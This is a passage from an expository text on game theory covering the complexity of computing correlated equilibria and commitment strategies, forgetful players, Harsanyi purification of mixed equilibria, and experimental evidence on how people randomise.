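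A bystander's payoff brings the total to 1 if player i names the right setting or declines the bet, and to 0 otherwise. To guarantee a total of 1, the mediator must include the settings of all earlier switches in player i's plan. Player i then declines the bet only if switch i is equally likely to be on or off, given those settings. With two switches, a lottery between "both on" and "both off" fails because player 2 could infer switch 2's setting from switch 1's and would bet on it. Each of the four combinations must have probability 1/4. With 30 switches, the mediator must randomise over more than a billion combinations.

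If the advice arrives move by move, player i hears only the advice to decline and doesn't learn the earlier settings, so a coin flip between "all on" and "all off" is enough. Cheval and colleagues prove that small lotteries are always enough for this kind of equilibrium, and for the agent-form and coarse kinds. The payoffs and incentives depend on only a limited number d of probabilities, and by Carathéodory's theorem a lottery over at most d + 1 combinations can reproduce all of them. The lottery serves as short evidence, so the problem is in NP.

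In games with two players and no chance moves, the best equilibrium can be found quickly when advice is given move by move. The same is true for the two coarse kinds of equilibrium in which a player who deviates stops following the advice altogether. For the agent-form kinds, the problem remains NP-complete.

*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Horn has since strengthened the result for whole plans from PSPACE-hard to EXPTIME-hard. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of them provably have no fast method, so this conclusion, unlike those about NP, does not depend on an unproved belief. No method can avoid exponential growth altogether, but exponential time is enough, because the full payoff table can be written out in that time.

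It is not clear how much of the difficulty comes from chance moves. Cheval and colleagues claimed that their PSPACE-hardness proof also covered games without chance moves, but withdrew the claim after finding that their replacement for those moves did not work. For two-player games without chance moves, an older result by von Stengel and Forges shows only that the problem is NP-hard.

Finding some correlated equilibrium with whole plans is easier than finding the best one. In work that used the AI model GPT Astra 6.2 interactively, Cheval and colleagues proved that this easier problem is in PPAD, the class that also contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. In a tree with N end points, their lottery needs at most 1 + N(N − 1) combinations, or 9,901 for N = 100.

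### Commitment

Bošanský and colleagues compare three ways for a leader to commit when there is one follower. Here S is the number of decision points and Z the number of end points:

| Game | Pure commitment | Randomised commitment | Randomised commitment with signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, no chance moves | About S(S + Z) steps | About SZ² steps | About SZ steps |
| Tree with chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard | About SZ steps |
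| Graph without cycles, no chance moves | About S(S + Z) steps | NP-hard | Open |

The first two rows and the graphs apply only to trees where players move one at a time. When players move simultaneously, finding the best randomised commitment is NP-hard even without chance moves, but the best commitment with signals can be found quickly.

Signals make the search easier. If the leader can offer two pairs of payoffs after some point in the game, a signal can also produce any weighted average of them. The possible payoff pairs therefore form a convex region, and the computer only has to store its corners. Without signals, chance moves can leave exponentially many separate possibilities, as with the ways of dividing the items.

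For trees with chance moves, Bošanský and colleagues also give fast approximation algorithms for pure and randomised commitment. Their method rounds the leader's payoffs but keeps the follower's exact, because a tiny error in them could make the follower choose a different action. For randomised commitment, halving the allowed error multiplies the running time by at most about eight.

### Forgetful players

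A single player who forgets but is never absentminded has a pure best strategy. Gimbert and colleagues report that finding it is NP-complete. The search is fast if the player forgets only their own actions. For an absentminded player who may randomise, the problem is ∃R-complete, because the expected payoff can be any polynomial. The problem remains NP-complete if an absentminded player must use a pure strategy.

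With an opponent, the best probabilities can be irrational even without absentmindedness. Gimbert and colleagues use a version of the forgetful guessing game in which player 1 wins n by picking L twice and 1 by picking R twice, as long as player 2 guesses the other side. With n = 2, player 1 picks L with probabilities x and y, and guarantees the smaller of

2xy and (1 − x)(1 − y).

The guaranteed payoff is largest at x = y = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, where it equals 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343. A computer can only approximate these numbers. Gimbert and colleagues combine such games to show that deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Nobody knows whether this comparison problem is in NP.

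Pure strategies avoid irrational numbers, but finding the best pure guarantee is also hard. The problem is complete for Σ₂, a class that contains NP. Checking what a proposed plan guarantees means finding the opponent's best reply, which is NP-hard if the opponent is forgetful too.

A game with forgetful players may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists is ∃R-hard. If players may fall short of their best reply by a small specified amount, the problem is Σ₂-complete, like the search for the best pure guarantee.

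### Does forbidding randomisation make the search easier?

Forbidding randomisation can make the search easier, leave it equally hard or make it harder:

| Problem | Pure strategies only | Randomising allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium: perfect information, two players, no chance moves | Fast | Fast |
| Best equilibrium: perfect information, many players, no chance moves | Fast | NP-hard |
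| Best equilibrium: perfect information, two players, chance moves | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Best Nash equilibrium: hidden moves, many players, perfect recall | In NP | ∃R-complete |
| Best guarantee: two-player zero-sum, hidden moves, perfect recall | NP-hard | Fast |

In the fourth row, the pure strategies are short evidence, because a computer can quickly check whether any player with perfect recall would gain by deviating.

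In the last row, linear programming quickly finds the best randomised guarantee, but there is no similarly fast method for pure strategies. Suppose chance draws one of several items, this time with probability proportional to its value. Player 1 sees the item and picks left or right. Player 2 sees neither the item nor the choice and guesses the side, and player 1 wins if the guess is wrong. A deterministic player 1 must assign each item to a side, and player 2 will guess the side with the larger total value. If the items are worth 3, 5 and 6, the most even split is 8 against 6, so player 1 can guarantee a win only 6/14 of the time. Finding the most even split is NP-hard in general, but player 1 can win half the time with any set of items by tossing a coin to choose the side.

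## Will players randomise as the equilibrium requires?

In the best equilibrium of the entry game, player 2 must play *a* with probability 1/2, although player 2 gets 0 either way. The lecture slides for Columbia University's *Nash Equilibrium* raise the question of why a player would randomise when every action in the mix is a best response, let alone with the exact probabilities that the others rely on.

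The objection is weaker when an opponent can exploit a departure from the equilibrium. In the card game, player 2 calls two-thirds of raises in equilibrium. If player 2 calls every raise instead, player 2 is no worse off at first, but once player 1 notices and stops bluffing, player 1's average payoff rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In the entry game, player 1 can do nothing to hurt player 2, so player 2 never has a reason to return to the required odds.

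### Do the others have to check the draw?

Chen and colleagues raise another difficulty. They write that mixed strategies in a game played over time assume that each player has a randomising device and that the other players can verify its outcome later.

The definition of equilibrium doesn't require players to actually randomise. In the entry game, player 1 chooses first and only needs to expect player 2 to play a with probability 1/2. Chen and colleagues' example doesn't require it either. Three players move in turn, each choosing between two actions with equal probability, which gives player 1 an average payoff of 1.5, compared with at most 1 in any pure subgame-perfect equilibrium. The later players respond to the actions they see, however those actions were chosen.

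Verification matters when the player who randomises prefers one of the actions, as the leader does in the commitment game, because that player is tempted to choose it too often. An indifferent player isn't tempted to do this, but also has no reason to use the probabilities the equilibrium requires.

### Harsanyi's reply

John Harsanyi answered the indifference objection in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973). He assumed that the payoffs in a model are only approximate, and that each player also has small likes and dislikes that the others can't see. Each player then almost always has a strict preference and acts on it, but seems to the others to be randomising. Game theorists call this purification, because pure strategies reproduce the mixed equilibrium.

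We can test this on the H-T-S game with M = 10, where the players choose at the same time and the best equilibrium needs randomising. Suppose each player gets a private bonus for choosing H, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let player 1 choose H with probability g and player 2 with probability h, and suppose neither chooses S.

For player 1, H is worth 10h plus the bonus, and T is worth 10(1 − h). Player 1 therefore chooses H if the bonus is above 10 − 20h, which has probability 20h − 9. Player 2 wins when the choices differ, so player 2 chooses H if the bonus is above 20g − 10, which has probability 11 − 20g. In equilibrium,

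g = 20h − 9 and h = 11 − 20g,

which gives g = 211/401, or about 0.526, and h = 191/401, or about 0.476. Player 1 chooses H whenever the bonus is above 0.474, and player 2 whenever it is above 0.524. Neither tosses a coin, and one of them wins the prize of 10 every time. If the largest possible bonus is 0.1 instead of 1, the probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.4975.

The probabilities stay close to 1/2 regardless of how the bonuses are distributed. Player 1's choice can depend on the bonus only if 10 − 20h lies between 0 and the largest possible bonus. If the largest bonus is 0.1, h has to be between 0.495 and 0.5. If h were outside this range, player 1 would choose the same action whatever the bonus, and player 2 would then respond to that action.

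Pei (2023), in *Lecture 14*, states the general theorem for finite games in which everyone moves once and at the same time. For any regular Nash equilibrium of such a game, adding small enough independent private shocks to the payoffs gives a new game with an equilibrium in which players almost always have strict preferences and choose each action about as often as before. "Regular" roughly means that the equations for the equilibrium probabilities have a solution that moves only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. For almost all payoffs, every equilibrium of the original game is regular.

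The theorem shows that a suitable equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it. In the project with two agents who can replace each other, each agent works with probability 0.9 for a payment of 5.56 on success. If one agent works 95% of the time instead, the other's effort adds only 0.14 to the probability of success. That effort is then worth 0.78 to the other agent but costs 1, so the other agent shirks. The first agent should then always work, and the total falls from 192.6 to 179. Babaioff and colleagues consider mixed equilibria weaker than pure ones partly because such adjustments lead to pure strategies. However, *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria* models a large population whose members have slightly different payoffs, and finds that learning can sometimes justify a mixed equilibrium, though its stability often depends on how the payoffs vary.

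### Private preferences in the entry game

Purification works less well in the entry game. Suppose first that player 2's payoffs change slightly and everyone knows it. If a gives player 2 an extra 0.01, player 2 always chooses a, player 1 stays out, and the total is 1. If b gives the extra 0.01, player 2 always chooses b, player 1 enters, and the total is about 2. In the H-T-S game, by contrast, giving player 1 a known bonus of 0.1 for choosing H only lowers player 2's probability of H from 0.5 to 0.495.

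Now suppose that player 2 has a private preference, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.07 in favour of b to 0.03 in favour of a. Player 2 chooses a whenever the preference favours it, which has probability 0.3. Making the preferences a hundred times smaller leaves this probability at 0.3, because player 2 has no other reason to choose either action. With M = 10, the totals are:

| Probability that player 2 prefers a | Player 1's choice | Expected total |
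|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | In | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | In | 4.4 |
| 0.49 | In | 5.92 |
| 0.6 | Out | 1 |

Private preferences can therefore produce most of the gain from randomising, but only by luck. Even a perfectly balanced preference isn't ideal, because a probability of exactly 1/2 leaves player 1 indifferent too. If player 1's own small preferences are equally balanced, player 1 enters only half the time, and the expected total is 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 1 = 3.5.

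The pure equilibria depend on the tie just as much. If player 2 is equally likely to prefer *a* or *b*, however slightly, then player 2 does not always choose *b* in any equilibrium. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) makes the same point about a player with two actions that have identical consequences. It calls an equilibrium weakly purifiable if some sequence of shrinking shocks leads to it, and Harsanyi purifiable if every such sequence does. The best equilibrium of the entry game is weakly purifiable, because we can choose shocks that make player 2 choose *a* with probability just under 50%. No equilibrium in which player 1 enters is Harsanyi purifiable.

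The game in which player 3 awards a prize is less sensitive to private preferences, because any favouritism that gives player 1 a chance between 0.4 and 0.6 is enough for the full total of 6. In the five-move game, the total falls from 12 to 6 or 4 if small private preferences move player 1's probability at the last move even slightly away from 1/2.

Private shocks also can't produce useful randomisation where there was no tie. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) adds independent shocks to the payoffs at every end point of finite trees with perfect information, for almost any original payoffs. If no player moves twice on the same path, only the backward-induction strategies are purifiable. In a centipede game, where players move repeatedly, other strategies can also be purifiable, because a player who unexpectedly continues may have unusual payoffs,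 but the outcome is still the one backward induction predicts.

### When later play determines the odds

Visible moves don't always make randomising fragile. In the endless waiting game, player 1 compares 1 from stopping now with the value of waiting. If player 2 stops at the next turn with probability s, waiting is worth

1.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 1.5s,

which equals 1 when s = 1/2. Small private preferences, halving each turn like the payoffs, can move s only slightly away from 1/2. The randomised equilibrium therefore survives, and so does the gain in the four-player version, because players 3 and 4 still strictly prefer to let the game begin.

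In the waiting game, by contrast, a player's choice depends on what the opponent will do next, so equilibrium determines the opponent's odds. Bhaskar and colleagues report a general result of this kind for endless games in which players move one at a time. For almost all payoffs, equilibria in which players respond only to the current situation, and always in the same way, are Harsanyi purifiable, even if they involve randomising.

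Randomised rewards and punishments for past behaviour are less robust. Pei describes an example from *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (1998) in which each person lives for two periods and, when young, can give something to the old person alive at the time. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Receives a gift when old | Receives nothing when old |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives when young** | 3 | 0 |
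| **Keeps everything when young** | 4 | 2 |

Each young person sees only whether the previous one gave. In one equilibrium, everyone who has seen a gift gives, and anyone who has not seen one gives with probability 1/2. Giving is then worth 3, and keeping everything is worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 3, so everyone is willing to follow this strategy. When they do, all of them give.

This equilibrium no longer exists once players have small private preferences. The next generation won't know what the current young person saw, so the young person's payoffs are the same whether or not the previous young person gave. A young person with a strict preference therefore makes the same choice in both cases, which means that giving doesn't change anyone's chance of receiving a gift later. If that chance is s, keeping everything is worth 2 + 2s and giving is worth 3s, so everyone keeps everything and gets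 2.

Bhaskar and colleagues extend this argument to all games in which one player moves at a time and everyone, with at most one exception, can see only a limited part of the past. In these games, an equilibrium is purifiable, even weakly, only if players ignore past events that no longer affect payoffs. The argument doesn't cover simultaneous moves, where two players can each respond to the past because the other does.

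Even with simultaneous moves, purification can depend on memory. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) studies equilibria in which players randomise based only on the previous round. These equilibria are not the limits of similar one-round-memory equilibria when each player receives small private shocks. But an earlier version, Bhaskar (2007), states that every equilibrium in which all actions always have positive probability is purifiable if the players with private shocks can use the whole history.

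Private information about the past creates a further problem. *(Ab)using Indifference* proves that, under weak conditions on private preferences, players don't act on private information that has no effect on their own preferences. This undermines the two-state strategies that raised the total in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to about 3.43. Players are supposed to defect in the harsh state and usually cooperate in the lenient one, but each action has the same expected payoff in both states. A player with a slight preference for cooperating would therefore cooperate in both, and bad signals would not lead to punishment. According to *(Ab)using Indifference*, such equilibria can survive if the private information slightly affects the player's own payoffs or helps predict what others will do. Cavounidis and colleagues found that uncertainty about patience causes similar problems.

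### Giving up a little

One can defend a fragile equilibrium by assuming that players don't always pursue tiny gains. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. If action a gives player 2 an extra 0.01 in the entry game, player 2 loses only 0.005 on average by tossing a fair coin instead of always choosing a. A player 2 who overlooks this loss can keep tossing the coin, and the total is then about 6 instead of 1.

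But the same tolerance allows player 2 to choose a with probability 0.6, or every time, since these choices give up even less payoff. Approximate equilibrium therefore permits the coin flip but gives player 1 no reason to expect it. *(Ab)using Indifference* suggests treating such equilibria as a sign that the model leaves something out, and saying what. For example, a judge might feel obliged to treat both sides equally.

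The sacrifice would be stranger in the five-move game. If (0, 3) became (0.01, 3), player 1 could still toss a fair coin at the last move and keep the total payoff at 12 instead of 4. But player 1 would then be giving up 0.005 at that move to support an outcome where they get only 2, when they would get 3 in the exact equilibrium.

### Probabilities as beliefs

Another defence is that the probabilities describe what the other players expect, not how anyone chooses. In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed when such expectations form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's beliefs. With three or more, the result needs stronger assumptions, which ensure among other things that any two players agree about what a third will do.

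In the H-T-S game, this means the players don't need to flip coins. Each picks H or T for any reason, the other considers both equally likely, and the total is 10 whatever they pick. In the entry game, it explains why player 1 enters, but not why the total should be 6. The total is 2 if player 2 always chooses b, and 10 if player 2 always chooses a and player 1 hasn't noticed. It averages 6 only if player 2 chooses a in half of the games, for example because half of the people in that position choose it.

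In the five-move game, player 1 stops at once, so play never reaches the random moves. The equilibrium therefore depends only on what the players believe about those moves, and experience can't correct a mistaken belief. Player 2 would have to expect exactly even odds at a move that neither player ever sees.

### Letting a device choose

Player 2 can also hand the decision to a device that everyone trusts, and a slight preference can then help. Suppose again that a pays player 2 an extra 0.01. If player 2 keeps the choice, player 1 stays out and player 2 gets 0. If player 2 can commit to a lottery before player 1 moves, it wants the highest probability of a at which player 1 still enters. This probability is 1/2, as the best equilibrium requires. Player 2 then gets 0.005 on average, and the total is about 6.

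A preference for b has the opposite effect. Player 2 would always choose b, and would have no reason to use a lottery.

The device has to make the choice itself, or the players need some way to punish player 2 for ignoring it. Counting how often player 2 chooses a is a poor substitute when the game is short. In ten rounds, a fair coin gives a at least six times with probability 38%, so six a's are weak evidence about whether player 2 is using the right odds. In 100 rounds, it gives a at least 60 times with probability of only about 3%.

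### How people mix in practice

People often come close to the predicted proportions when an opponent can exploit any deviation. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, 25 pairs played 105 rounds of a card game. Each player secretly chose a joker or one of three number cards, and player 1 won if both chose the joker or if they chose different number cards. In equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20%, so player 1 wins 40% of rounds. In the experiment, player 1 won about 41%.

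People can choose their moves in the right proportions without randomising properly. When James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed O'Neill's data in 1990, they found that players' choices depended on earlier rounds, so an opponent who spotted the pattern could have exploited it.

Professional footballers do better. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta reported in 2003 on 1,417 penalty kicks in European matches. He divided them by whether the kicker and the goalkeeper chose the kicker's stronger side, and found these scoring rates:

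| | Goalkeeper chooses the weaker side | Goalkeeper chooses the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker chooses the weaker side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kicker chooses the stronger side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

If the goalkeeper chooses the weaker side with probability x, the kicker is indifferent when

58.3x + 95.0(1 − x) = 92.9x + 69.9(1 − x),

which gives x = 42.0%. Goalkeepers chose that side 42.3% of the time. The same calculation predicts that kickers should choose it 38.5% of the time, and they did so in 40.0% of kicks. Palacios-Huerta also found no sign that players' choices depended on their earlier ones.

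*When are mixed equilibria relevant?* (Friedman and Zhao, 2021) tested two games in which the equilibrium proportions differ from those that guarantee a player the highest minimum payoff. Subjects faced either one random opponent or the average choice of a group, and they could either set probabilities or only choose single actions. The equilibrium predicted behaviour better than the payoff-guaranteeing proportions in every treatment, and it predicted relatively well when subjects faced the group average. This fits Harsanyi's view, in which a population can show the right proportions even if no individual randomises.

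These results support randomised equilibria most where being predictable hurts a player, as in the H-T-S game. A goalkeeper who always dives to the same side concedes more goals once kickers notice, but a judge in the entry game loses nothing by always striking down patents.
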